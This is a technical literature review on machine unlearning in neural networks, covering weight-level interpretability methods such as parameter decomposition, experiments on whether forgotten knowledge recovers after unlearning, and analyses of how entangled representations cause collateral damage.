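A mask also records only which weights could learn a detail. To produce an email address, the model needs the weights in the mask and many others that process the question, pass the information on and turn it into text. Two weights in the same mask may not depend on each other, and a weight in the mask may be useless without a particular weight outside it. LACUNA's precision score treats each weight as either inside or outside the mask, so a method that ignores these dependencies could score 1.

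The same technique could test dependencies if researchers planted facts that rely on one another. They could confine "Ana works for Norvik" to one mask and "Norvik is based in Oslo" to another, then ask which city Ana's employer is based in. If the model answers by combining the two facts, erasing either should stop it from answering correctly, but it should still be able to name Ana's employer after Norvik's location is erased. A method meant to model dependencies would have to predict this pattern from the weights and activations before the edit.

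## Reading knowledge directly from the weights

Researchers plant facts because nobody can tell what an ordinary language model stores by looking at its weights, though this is possible in a small enough network. The methods in this section start from the weights, whereas tracing methods start from activations and do not determine which weights produced them. "Dependency" here means that several weights carry out one computation together, even if they are in different layers.

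### Logical clauses in a two-layer network

Combinatorial interpretability is a way of reading small networks trained on logical formulas. Suppose a network should answer yes if inputs A and B are both on, or if C and D are both on. Each of these conditions is a clause. One hidden neuron could have weights of 1 on A and B, weights of 0 on C and D, and a bias of −1. After a ReLU, it outputs 1 if A and B are both on and 0 otherwise. A second neuron does the same for C and D, and the network answers yes if either neuron's output is above zero. The first neuron's weights show that it detects "A and B".

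Trained networks are messier because one neuron may encode several clauses and can then respond to mixtures of them, such as A with C. The network also learns neurons with negative outgoing weights that cancel these false positives.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used such networks to examine what unlearning leaves behind. They treated each clause as a concept, used formulas with four to eight clauses, and reproduced three methods:

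- Gradient ascent raises the loss on the clause to be forgotten.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the network further on that clause, records how the weights changed, and subtracts that change from the original network.
- Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the original's answers on data without the clause.

They tuned each method until the network stopped recognising the forgotten clause but still recognised the others. Then they fine-tuned the network and counted the rounds it needed to recognise the forgotten clause 80% of the time, with a limit of 60 rounds. The table gives medians for formulas whose clauses share no variables. The last column gives the cosine distance between the old and new weights for the clause, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

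| Method | Rounds, forgotten clause only | Rounds, all clauses | Rounds, other clauses only | Distance, positive / negative neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never recovered) | 0.000 / 0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) | 0.004 / 0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 | Never | Never | 1.013 / 0.989 |

Gradient ascent and the task vector method inhibited the clause without removing its code. In the small example, lowering the first neuron's bias from −1 to −2 would have this effect. The neuron would never turn on, but its weights would still single out A and B.

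Cosine distance ignores length, so it doesn't measure how strong the remaining pattern is. Shrinking the neuron's two weights from 1 to 0.4 would also silence it, and the distance would still be 0. But Kodama and colleagues also plotted the weights, which stayed very close to the originals after these two methods.

The distances for distillation are weaker evidence than they look, because a new network need not put a clause in the same neuron as the old one did. Even a new network trained on the complete formula would probably score about 1, unless someone first matched its neurons to the old network's. The recovery times are more convincing, since only the distilled network failed to relearn the clause from a mixture that included it. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new encoding of the other clauses doesn't easily accommodate another. However, distillation is closer to retraining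 than to editing, since the new network never learned the clause.

### Recovery from other clauses

In another set of formulas, where some clauses shared variables, fine-tuning on the other clauses brought back the forgotten one more often. When gradient ascent was used for unlearning, the share of networks that never recovered fell from 54% to 17%. With the task vector method, every network recovered, and the median recovery time fell from 14 rounds to 6.

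Before any unlearning, both the formula and the first-layer weights show which clauses share variables. A dependency known in advance therefore helped predict whether forgotten knowledge would come back, which is one thing an explanation of unlearning should do.

Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for the recovery. Unlearning might be so shallow that any small movement of the weights undoes it, or training on the other clauses might reverse the changes unlearning made. For each neuron, they took the weights on a clause's variables and measured how much of the change during fine-tuning lay along the same line as the change during unlearning, with a score of 1 meaning all of it. Average scores were 0.91 to 1.00 for the task vector method and 0.71 to 1.00 for gradient ascent. Random movement would score about 0.3 to 0.4 for clauses of this size, so random drift is a poor explanation.

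The case for a directed reversal is weaker. The variables in a clause are interchangeable, so almost any systematic training tends to move their weights together. Suppose unlearning lowers two weights from 1 to 0.8. The score is 1 whether fine-tuning then raises both to 0.9 or lowers both to 0.7, because the measure ignores the sign.

The recovery times are also based only on correct yes answers, so a network that had become more likely to answer yes to everything would count as having recovered. The distilled networks didn't recover when fine-tuned on the same data, which is some evidence against that bias as the explanation. Kodama and colleagues also measured false alarms, and publishing those figures for the recovered networks would help settle the question.

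Reading clauses from weights works here because the experimenters know the formula and the network has only two layers. In a language model, nobody has a list of the clauses to look for, and many computations use the same weight matrices, so one would first have to separate the computations.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition tries to do this. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long vector θ and look for components that add up to it:

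P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C = θ.

Each component has as many entries as θ, so it can include weights from any number of layers. It can also combine weights in any proportion, so it doesn't have to follow the original coordinates, as the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian do. Braun and colleagues argue that even if a network stored the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, a single vector would still contain all of it. Removing that vector should affect only inputs for which the network uses the fact.

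The network from the first section, which reports cats and dogs, splits easily. The cat component contains the incoming weight from the cat input and the outgoing weight to the cat output, and the dog component contains the corresponding weights for dogs. Together, the two components contain all the weights except the bias. Removing the dog component does not change the output for a picture that shows only a cat.

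Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the method of Braun and colleagues, finds components by training them to meet three requirements:

1. They must add up to the original weights. The training loss includes the squared difference between their sum and θ.
2. Each input should need only a few of them. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output, keeps the few highest-scoring ones, and runs the network with only those. The loss rises if the output differs from the original network's.
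3. Each should be simple. The loss penalizes components that involve more layers, or matrices of higher rank, than they need. A rank-one matrix uvᵀ reads one direction v in its input and writes one direction u in its output, while a matrix of rank 5 needs five such pairs.

The second requirement rules out treating every weight as a separate component, and the third rules out counting the whole network as a single one.

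This method takes a lot of memory and computation because every component is as large as the network. It also works only if the researcher correctly guesses how many components an input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduce both problems. They split each matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, and train small networks to predict the importance g of each piece for a given input, from 0 to 1. They then multiply each piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with g = 1 stays whole and a piece with g = 0 can be reduced by any amount. The pieces and the predictions are trained to keep the network's output the same under this scaling, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0.

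The random amounts matter because pieces can depend on each other. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both should count as important. A method that always removed all the unimportant pieces together would miss them. Random removal also detects pairs in which either piece can replace the other, because it sometimes removes both. But only one of the two needs to count as important for the output to stay correct, so this method, like L-FOCI, may overlook the second copy of a fact that unlearning needs to erase.

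### From toy models to language models

Both methods did well on toy networks where researchers could work out the correct components. One such network compresses 40 inputs into 10 hidden numbers, then reconstructs them. Braun and colleagues recovered one component for each input, and these components matched the true weights in direction with a cosine similarity of 0.996 but were about 6% too small. The stochastic method matched the direction to three decimal places and the size to within about 1%.

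A harder network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron contributes to several. Braun and colleagues found a component for each function, even when they divided the neurons between two layers, although more of the components then mixed two functions. The stochastic method also worked with three layers, but each of its subcomponents belongs to a single matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore had to group them across layers afterwards, which was easy because they knew the right answer. Their results for the deeper networks also depended on the random seed.

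Grouping is harder when nobody knows the answer, and Mayner's comparison of K-FAC with coactivation was a test of this step.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic method, a step towards language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed all but the weights that convert tokens to numbers and back in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their version, VPD, also searches for the removals that do the most damage. The resulting decomposition had 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token.

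The decomposition is far from exact. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after 12% of its training. When an adversary had 20 steps to choose which "unimportant" subcomponents to remove, the output changed by a KL divergence of 0.83. With 320 steps, the change was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues think substantially more robustness is achievable, though they don't want it to be complete, because an adversary can exploit accidental interference between parts that the model hardly uses.

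*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes a weight matrix into components, links each one to a feature of the activations, and trains them to reproduce the matrix's own output. The paper applies this method to models as large as 8 billion parameters. It compares the method with VPD on one matrix from each of three models, and also traces a known circuit through components in several attention heads. In one test, a language model had to spot the odd one out among five texts, four of which activated the same component. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with the paper's components and 20% with VPD's, which is the rate for guessing.

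Their method drops the requirement that components add up to the original weights, because they found that this requirement and VPD's other extra objectives had mixed or negative effects. Dropping it may help to interpret a matrix, but it is a drawback for explaining unlearning, because if the components don't account for all of the original weights, unlearning may change something that none of them describes.

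### Writing an unlearning update in components

No published study seems to have used parameter decomposition to explain what an unlearning method changed. Braun and colleagues mention unlearning only as a possible application. Cao and colleagues propose "parameter diffing" to identify the mechanisms that fine-tuning changed, but leave it to future work. What follows is therefore a proposal.

Let W be a matrix in the original network and W′ the same matrix after unlearning. One could write the change as

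W′ − W = Σ a_c u_c v_cᵀ + E,

where u_c v_cᵀ are the original subcomponents, a_c is the change in the strength of each, and E is whatever doesn't fit. A value of −1 means that unlearning removed the subcomponent, −0.5 means that it halved it, and 0 means that it left it alone. Here are the three edits from the first section in this form:

| Edit | Cat, incoming | Dog, incoming | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
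| Lower b from 0 to −2 | 0 | 0 | Bias falls by 2 |
| Set the dog's incoming weight to 0 | 0 | −1 | Nothing |
| Set both incoming weights to 0 | −1 | −1 | Nothing |

The first row shows that the dog subcomponent is intact, so resetting the bias should bring dogs back. The last row shows that the network should lose cats too. In this network, each incoming subcomponent is a single weight, so subtracting the weights gives the same numbers as the decomposition. The decomposition also shows which inputs use each subcomponent. In a larger network, where one weight belongs to many subcomponents, the two methods would also give different numbers.

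The closest existing work is Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, which splits trained weights into one part per concept and unlearns a concept by subtracting its part. For the cats in CIFAR-10, the part of a layer's weights W that belongs to cats is

W_cat = W Σ_cat (Σ_cat + Σ_other)⁻¹,

where each Σ contains the products of the layer's inputs, summed over pictures of that kind. (If the sum has no inverse, they use a standard substitute.) Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, and one of them has a total squared activity of 9 on cats and 1 on everything else. The formula then assigns 90% of that input's weights to cats, and unlearning at full strength leaves 10%. On a ResNet18, this reduced accuracy on the chosen class and left the other classes largely intact.

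These parts are unique only once someone has chosen the pictures, though Kwon and colleagues present them as unique, unlike those of earlier decompositions. With nine times as many pictures of other things, the cats' share in the example would fall from 90% to 50%. The formula also treats the weights before training as zero, so it would find a cat part even in an untrained network. It measures how much cat pictures use a weight, which isn't the same as what the network learned from them.

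*Unmerge* (2026) applies a similar idea to the weight change from training, and subtracts an estimate of the forget set's contribution. This is exact only if the contributions of the forget and retain sets add up. Suppose training on either set alone would raise a weight from 0 to 1, and training on both also raises it to 1. Subtracting the forget set's contribution would return the weight to 0, but retraining on the retain set alone would set it to 1.

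Bushnaq and colleagues used a component from VPD to edit a model by hand. They found a subcomponent that the model uses after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed what it writes so that the model would continue with "o". For comparison, they trained a small add-on to the same matrix to do the same thing. Trained on 947 examples, the add-on did less damage to other text than the manual edit. Trained on only ten, it did less damage than the manual edit to nearby text but more elsewhere. They acknowledge that they chose a favourable case. The edit shows that a component can guide a change to the weights, but explaining a change that another method has already made is a different task.

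### Do the old components fit the new network?

VPD's subcomponents may be too few to capture much of an unlearning update. Changing only the strengths of its 9,972 subcomponents can alter the matrices they describe in at most 9,972 independent directions, out of about 28 million, one for each weight. On average, a random change in the weights would have only about 0.035% of its squared size in those directions, and the rest would end up in E. An unlearning update isn't random, but nobody has measured how much of one would lie in those directions.

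Unlearning could also change what a subcomponent writes, as the emoticon edit did, and the equation could include such changes. But with enough subcomponents, changing their outputs can reproduce any update, usually in many ways, so a perfect fit would explain nothing. A useful description has to restrict which changes it allows and still account for most of the update.

*Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) reports that 99.98% of the squared size of a fine-tuning update lay outside the directions in which the original matrices act most strongly. A random update would also lie mostly outside any small set of directions, so this result doesn't rule out reading knowledge from the weights. The paper also measured strong directions, which aren't the same as learned components, and its updates came from ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rather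 than unlearning.

Different decompositions of the same network may also support different explanations. In the toy network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, Braun and colleagues split the neurons' output weight matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. The stochastic method found a single component of rank 50 that all the functions use. If someone changed that matrix to make the network forget one function, the edit could be described as removing one component under the first decomposition, which would imply little damage to other functions, but as altering a shared component under the second, which would imply more.

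Bushnaq and colleagues think their answer is right and attribute the earlier one to a poorly chosen number of components. Their argument is reasonable, since their components reproduce the network's computations more cleanly. But their method also splits this matrix into roughly one piece per function if the penalty on importance is too strong. On a toy network, they could recognise that setting as bad from its high errors and low importance values. Choosing the right setting would be harder for a language model, where every decomposition so far has sizeable errors.

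Researchers could instead decompose the unlearned network and compare its components with those of the original. Because two decompositions of the same network can differ, they would have to decompose the original several times with different random seeds and count only differences larger than those between the repeats. Decomposing a retrained model as well would show which differences to expect from successful unlearning.

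Even an unchanged component may play a different role after unlearning. If unlearning removes the component that recognises the Space Needle but leaves the one that turns this recognition into "Seattle", the second component would no longer receive its usual input. Another component might also start to compensate. The importance predictions come from the original network, so researchers would have to measure them again after unlearning. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly one component influences another, but not the function that connects them. Predicting the effect of a large edit would require that function.

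The two-layer networks of Kodama and colleagues would be a good place to test this approach. Researchers could decompose a network before unlearning, express the unlearning update in terms of the resulting components, and use the result to predict how quickly each clause will return. They could also check whether the components correspond to the clauses, since the clauses are visible in the weights. To be useful, the prediction would have to beat one based only on how far the weights moved.

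## Suppression, recovery and damage to retained knowledge

An account of dependencies should predict, among other things, whether forgotten knowledge can come back and what else an edit damages. Most experiments examine only one of these. For recovery, "dependency" here means that some weights control whether the model uses what other weights store. For damage, it means entanglement, the degree to which forgotten and retained knowledge use the same internal structure.

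### Which parts bring the knowledge back

Unlearning could stop a model from stating a fact by changing the value vectors in its MLP layers, by changing the coefficients that multiply them (the neurons' activations), or by changing what the attention heads pass on. Hong, Zou and colleagues tried to find out which by putting parts of the original model back into the unlearned one in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024).

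They used LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, and chose ten familiar concepts for each, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. For every concept, they trained the model to forget 6,000 passages of the kind it had originally learned from. One method taught the model to prefer other answers, and another raised the loss on the passages while keeping outputs on other text close to the original. The researchers then restored one kind of part in five neighbouring layers at a time and calculated

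recovery = 1 − (distance from the original model's outputs after restoring) / (distance before restoring).

The distance is the mean squared difference between the scores that two models give to the possible next tokens. If restoring a part reduces it from 10 to 2, the recovery is 0.8.

| Part restored | Recovery | Recovery with the other parts held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 | Very small |
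| Attention outputs, middle and late layers | Above 0.3 | About 0.08 (LLaMA) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs | Above 0.9 at the peak | n/a |

The attention results depend on later MLP layers. Restoring an attention output changes the hidden state those layers receive, which changes their coefficients. When Hong and colleagues held those coefficients fixed, most of the benefit disappeared.

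Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods leave the knowledge in the value vectors and change how the model retrieves it. The low score for restoring the value vectors is weak evidence for this. Suppose a neuron had a coefficient of 2 and a value of 1.5, so it added 3 to the right answer, and unlearning reduced these to 0 and 0.5. Restoring only the value gives 0 × 1.5 = 0, even though unlearning had removed two-thirds of the value. The high score for restoring the coefficients is better evidence, because the original coefficients would not have brought the outputs back if unlearning had ruined the value vectors in the last layers.

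But those coefficients come from the original model, which has already retrieved the fact before its last layers, so copying them gives the unlearned model much of the answer. Copying the original's final outputs would give a recovery of exactly 1, regardless of what the unlearned model had retained. The experiment therefore shows that the last layers can still express the fact, but not that the earlier layers can still retrieve it. With planted facts, researchers could run a control by copying the same coefficients into a model that never learned the fact.

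### Recovery after further training

Further training tests whether the unlearned model can produce the knowledge without activations from the original. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the Xu whose team built the essential graph) applied six methods to Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three were gradient ascent, training on random labels, and negative preference optimization, which penalizes the model for favouring the forgotten text. The other three were variants that also protect retained text. The forget sets contained scientific abstracts, computer code or mathematics problems. Some models received one request to forget, and others up to 100 in a row.

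Even at the highest learning rate used for single unlearning requests, gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's accuracy at predicting the forgotten text only from 78.9% to 60.3%, and brief training on that text raised it to 76.9%. Results varied much more after 100 requests. The table gives token accuracy before and after retraining on the forgotten text. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

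| Method | Learning rate | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain penalty | 0.000005 | 9.1% → 81.1% | 6.2% → 64.8% |
| Gradient ascent with retain penalty | 0.00003 | 9.0% → 1.7% | 6.2% → 1.6% |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.000005 | 51.0% → 82.7% | 52.3% → 65.5% |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.00003 | 37.8% → 57.0% | 37.9% → 45.6% |
| Random labels | 0.000005 | 0.1% → 80.8% | 0.4% → 65.3% |
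| Random labels | 0.00003 | 0.0% → 4.3% | 0.0% → 2.8% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence in the paper that output tests can't predict recovery. The two models had almost identical scores after unlearning, but one recovered completely and the other didn't recover at all.

But neither of them had forgotten selectively. Xu and colleagues reserve the term "irreversible forgetting" for a permanent loss confined to the forget set, and no model in the table showed it. Accuracy on the two sets either recovered together or stayed low together. The models that didn't recover were broken, so they are poor examples of erasure.

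Some of the damage may have come from the retraining. After six requests at the higher learning rate, a model unlearned with another variant of gradient ascent still scored 77.0% on the forget set. Retraining it on that same text lowered its score to 61.6%.

Successful recoveries are also hard to interpret when the model trains on the forgotten text, because it may simply be learning the text again. Several models ended up with higher accuracy on the forget set than the original model had, up to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning strengthened the features associated with the text, but extra training on the text would also raise accuracy. Giving a retrained model the same brief training would show how much of the score comes from new learning.

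### What the activations predicted

Xu and colleagues looked for internal signs of which models would recover. In each layer, they found the direction along which the activations varied most, then measured how far unlearning had turned it and how far the average activation had moved along it. They also measured the similarity of all the activations, using centered kernel alignment, and the diagonal of the Fisher information.

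With gradient ascent at low learning rates, the main direction hardly turned, the similarity stayed near 1, and the models recovered. At the highest learning rate with many requests, both measures fell sharply, especially in deep layers, and retraining did not restore them. Where the activations recovered, training on retained or even unrelated text restored them about as well as training on the forget set.

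These measures distinguish a working model from a broken one, but may show nothing more. The main direction in a layer describes what many texts have in common, whereas knowledge of a few abstracts could occupy a minor direction. A model retrained without those abstracts would probably also have a main direction close to the original's, so high similarity does not rule out erasure. If the activations recover after training on unrelated text, that shows the model is working normally again, but not that it retains knowledge of the abstracts.

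Xu and colleagues also offer a theory based on dependencies between layers. Changing two weight matrices from W₁ and W₂ to W₁ + E₁ and W₂ + E₂ changes their product by

W₂E₁ + E₂W₁ + E₂E₁.

The last term is an interaction, which appears only if both layers change. Adding layers creates many more such terms. Suppose 32 layers each multiply their input by 1, and unlearning raises every multiplier to 1.1. The output rises from 1 to about 21.1. Adding up each layer's separate effect would predict a rise to only 4.2, so interactions account for most of the change. According to the theory, changes in a few layers are reversible because they produce few interactions, while comparable changes spread over many layers are irreversible.

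The theory explains why widespread changes can have large effects, but a large effect isn't necessarily hard to reverse. In the example, dividing one layer's multiplier by 21.1 restores the output exactly. A change to a single layer can also be permanent in practice, since setting all its weights to zero deletes anything stored only there. The experiments don't test the theory, because they varied the learning rate and the number of requests, which both affect the size of the changes as well as their spread. A proper test would make changes of equal total size in two layers and in 32, then compare the recoveries.

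### Recovery with the weights unchanged

If knowledge returns while the weights stay fixed, new learning can't be the reason. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked for such recoveries with UNPACT, a method that needs only a model's inputs and output probabilities. It measures how much each token of a question contributes to an answer:

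contribution = log-probability of the answer with the whole question − log-probability with that token removed.

A key token is one whose removal from a question makes the original answer much less likely. For example, "Scotland" might be a key token in a question about nurses' pay. Zhang and colleagues compared the key tokens before and after unlearning, using three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and six unlearning methods. The table gives averages over the methods. Its first two columns show how often the key tokens stayed much the same, and the last shows how many lost answers came back when the prompt emphasized the original key tokens.

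| Material | Same key tokens, answer retained | Same key tokens, answer lost | Lost answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 69.6% | 35.4% | 51.2% |
| Harry Potter books | 49.6% | 28.2% | 30.7% |
| Hazardous biology (multiple choice) | 24.3% | 18.0% | 54.4% |

Zhang and colleagues infer that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on the words that support the right answer. The first two columns can't show whether this is the cause, because the key tokens after unlearning are the ones that support whatever answer the model then gives. A different answer will often rely on different words, whatever caused the change.

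The recoveries are stronger evidence, since the added emphasis mostly repeats words from the question and the weights don't change. The news and book questions have open answers, so much of the information must still have been in the weights. The biology figure is less persuasive because the researchers tried several combinations of words for each question, and three random guesses among four options would include the right one 58% of the time. Sampling several answers to the unchanged question, which also allows repeated guesses, recovered 31.3%. A model that never learned the material would be a better comparison.

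These results fit Hong and colleagues' conclusion that unlearning changes retrieval more than storage, but they don't show which weights control retrieval. Neither group measured a dependency in the original model and used it to predict which facts would return. The closest example is still the two-layer networks, where clauses that shared variables with other clauses returned more often.

### Three kinds of entanglement

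Researchers often explain collateral damage by saying that forgotten and retained knowledge are entangled. This could mean that the two use the same weights, occupy the same directions in activation space, or have aligned gradients. Small examples show that one of these can hold without another.

Changing weights to forget one input doesn't necessarily damage the output for a retained input that uses the same weights. For example, suppose an output equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the forgotten input produces activations of (1, 1), and the retained input produces (1, −1). Both inputs use both weights, but lowering each weight by 0.5 lowers the forgotten output by 1 and leaves the retained output unchanged, because the two activation patterns are at right angles.

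Whether a shared direction leads to damage depends on where the edit is made. In the cat-and-dog network from the first section, the two animals share a direction because both use the same hidden unit. Cutting the dog's incoming weight preserves what the network knows about cats, while disabling the unit removes what it knows about both animals.

Gradients describe only the effect of the next small step. If the forget and retain gradients point the same way, a small step along them raises both losses. But the retain gradient can be zero even when both outputs depend on the same weight, which leaves no alignment to detect. Suppose the forgotten activations are (1, 0), the retained activations are (1, 1), and the network already gives exactly the right retained output. With a squared-error loss, the retain gradient is zero, yet lowering w₁ by 1 changes both outputs by 1.

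### Varying the model and nothing else

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, published in September 2026, compares six language models with different amounts of entanglement, using the same data and algorithms for each. Each model has 254 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia. The forget set is the biology text, which makes up about 3.7% of the training text.

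The researchers controlled entanglement with masked training. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. During masked training, biology articles could update only these reserved weights. The researchers switched off the reserved weights for a random tenth of the other articles, and the rest updated all the weights as usual. The six models used masked training for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training.

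To check that this worked, the researchers averaged each article's final-layer hidden states into a single point and measured how well the biology points separated from the others. Separation increased with more masked training on all three measures, and the biggest increase came between 40% and 60%. Articles on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry also separated from the remaining articles, but only a quarter to a third as much.

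They then applied three unlearning algorithms, none of which had information about the reserved weights. They compared results when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, and measured damage as the rise in loss on retained articles.

| Algorithm | What it does | Damage in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled models |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology and lowers it on retained articles | About 4 times |
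| Weight divergence regularization | Moves the weights far from the original while training on retained articles | About 1.3 times |
| Representation misdirection | Pushes biology activations in a random direction and holds retained ones still | About 4 times |

The results point in the same direction for all three algorithms, but they aren't equally strong. For weight divergence, the error ranges overlap. Representation misdirection did about a hundredth as much damage as weight divergence, and with it the model with 20% masked training did as well as the least entangled ones, even though its hidden states were still poorly separated. The five repeats of each setting reran only the unlearning, so there was just one trained model per level of masking. Chance differences between those models could account for some of the pattern, though probably not for a fourfold gap that appears with two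 very different algorithms.

Neighbouring subjects are a harder test because none of the algorithms was designed to protect them. Gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to them in the most entangled model. Ranking the models by damage gave the same order under weight divergence, though the errors overlapped, and no clear order under representation misdirection.

The researchers acknowledge that masked training may change more than entanglement. It teaches the model to handle other subjects without the reserved weights, so damaging those weights should affect those subjects less, regardless of the hidden states. Confining biology to so few weights may also make the model learn it less thoroughly, in which case a smaller edit could raise the loss by 0.4. The experiment is good evidence that a model's internal organization affects collateral damage. It doesn't establish which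 kind of entanglement is responsible, because masked training separates the weights directly, the researchers measured the activations, and the gradients probably separated too.

Weight divergence may have shown a weak effect because it doesn't use the forget set, so alignment between forget and retain gradients can't directly affect its steps. The two algorithms that use the forget set showed much larger effects, as one would expect if alignment matters. But the reserved weights are only a few percent of each layer, so an algorithm that moves weights everywhere would gain little from having biology in separate weights, which could also explain the weak result.

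### Gradients before and after grokking

In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) compared image classifiers from before and after grokking, a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. They made both forget part of two CIFAR-10 classes and measured the cosine similarity between the forget and retain gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity fell from 0.999 before grokking to 0.426 after it in a ResNet, and from 0.990 to 0.521 in a simpler network.

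They conclude that grokking separates knowledge into modules and that this reduces collateral damage. In their results, the grokked networks were more accurate after unlearning, but they had also been more accurate before it. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the ResNet lost when it was made to forget 15% of the images in the two classes.

| Method | Before grokking: forgotten / retained | After grokking: forgotten / retained |
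|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 0.9 / 0.7 | 20.5 / 10.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.8 / 4.0 | 29.1 / 19.0 |
| Ascent on forgotten, descent on retained (∇τ) | 29.0 / 17.4 | 52.9 / 15.7 |
| Fisher forgetting | 2.7 / 2.1 | 19.6 / 0.6 |

The grokked network always forgot more, but with SCRUB and gradient ascent it also lost more of what it should have kept. Only Fisher forgetting, the noise-based method of Golatkar and colleagues, was clearly selective. It left the grokked network with 80.4% accuracy on the forgotten images, 99.4% on the retained images and 80.9% on new ones. That is roughly what one would expect of a network retrained without the forgotten images, since it would still learn from most of the images in both classes.

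Incomplete training is a simpler explanation for the gradient similarity than modules. At a minimum of the training loss, the forget and retain gradients, weighted by the number of examples, must cancel, so their cosine similarity is −1 (ignoring any penalty on large weights). A similarity of 0.999 means that the same step would still improve both sets, and the ResNet had only 79% accuracy on the retained images at that point. The similarity has to fall as training approaches a minimum, whether or not the network develops modules.

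Liang and Li also model the expected similarity as pρ, where p is the probability that an example uses a given module and ρ is the similarity between gradients within a module. They interpret the measured values as p ≈ 0.5, which assumes that ρ is close to 1. But the measurement can't distinguish this from p = 1 and ρ = 0.5, in which case every example would use the same weights and the gradients would be less closely aligned.

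Their evidence on activations is that centered kernel alignment between forgotten and retained images fell from 0.459 to 0.129. This measure normally compares activations for the same inputs, so it is unclear what comparing different images means.

A second experiment makes its comparison within a single network. Liang and Li trained Phi-1.5, a small language model, on the TOFU questions and compared the questions it learned early with those it learned late. When they used gradient ascent to make it forget 50 questions, extraction strength fell from 0.597 to 0.344 for early questions and to 0.518 for late ones. The model also retained more of its other knowledge when the forgotten questions were early ones. Liang and Li call the early questions "locally grokked", but grokking normally means late improvement on new data, and these questions may just have been easier. They accept that the cause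 of the advantage is still unknown.

### Wider networks

In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, Alon and Dar (2025) varied the width of image classifiers, which changes the number of weights in each layer. They tested five unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, tuning each method separately at every width. For a given loss of accuracy on new images, the methods usually produced more forgetting in wide networks, which made almost no errors on their training images, than in narrow ones.

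The researchers also examined where unlearning changed the classifier's decisions. They drew 300 planes through the space of possible images, each containing one forgotten image and two other training images, and compared the labels at 2,500 points on each plane before and after unlearning. In wide networks, more labels changed close to forgotten images and fewer elsewhere. The exception was a method that uses only the retain set. It failed to change the predictions for harmful training examples.

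Alon and Dar measured outputs, so their results don't establish that wide networks have room to keep knowledge in separate weights. Separate activation directions or less aligned gradients would explain the results equally well. Unlearning may also remove something different from wide networks. A wide network that has memorized an unusual picture can lose that one answer and keep its general rules, but if a narrow network gets the picture right only by applying a general rule, changing the answer means damaging the rule.

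The same explanation could apply to grokking. Liang and Li's grokked networks had 100% accuracy on their training images and the earlier networks had much lower accuracy, so both studies compare a network that has fitted its training data with one that hasn't. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to compare networks with equal accuracy on training and new images but different internal organization.

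### Separating the explanations

Earlier experiments narrow the possibilities only a little. In Samanta and colleagues' small networks, suppressing the forgotten feature's output left the retained feature unharmed, which confirms that a shared direction alone doesn't cause damage. Lee and colleagues' experiment with planted facts can't test the effect of shared weights, because both sets of value vectors they compared also held retained knowledge.

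Habbati and colleagues found forget and retain gradients concentrated in the same late layers of a ResNet18. Two gradients can be large in the same layers and still be at right angles, so this finding doesn't show that the forget and retain gradients were aligned.

The six Wikipedia models would allow more direct tests. To test gradient alignment, researchers could remove from each unlearning step the part that would raise the loss on retained articles. If the most and least entangled models then suffered equal damage, alignment would explain the original difference. To test shared weights, they could take the model with the most masked training, freeze its reserved weights, and unlearn biology using only the other weights. If the model's advantage came from having biology in separate weights, it should lose that advantage.

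Testing whether separate activation directions reduce damage to retained knowledge would require training new models. Researchers could add a training penalty that separates the hidden states for biology from those for other subjects, while letting every article update every weight. If this reduced the damage as much as masked training did, separate weights would be unnecessary. Researchers would still have to measure the gradients, because separating the hidden states could also separate the gradients.

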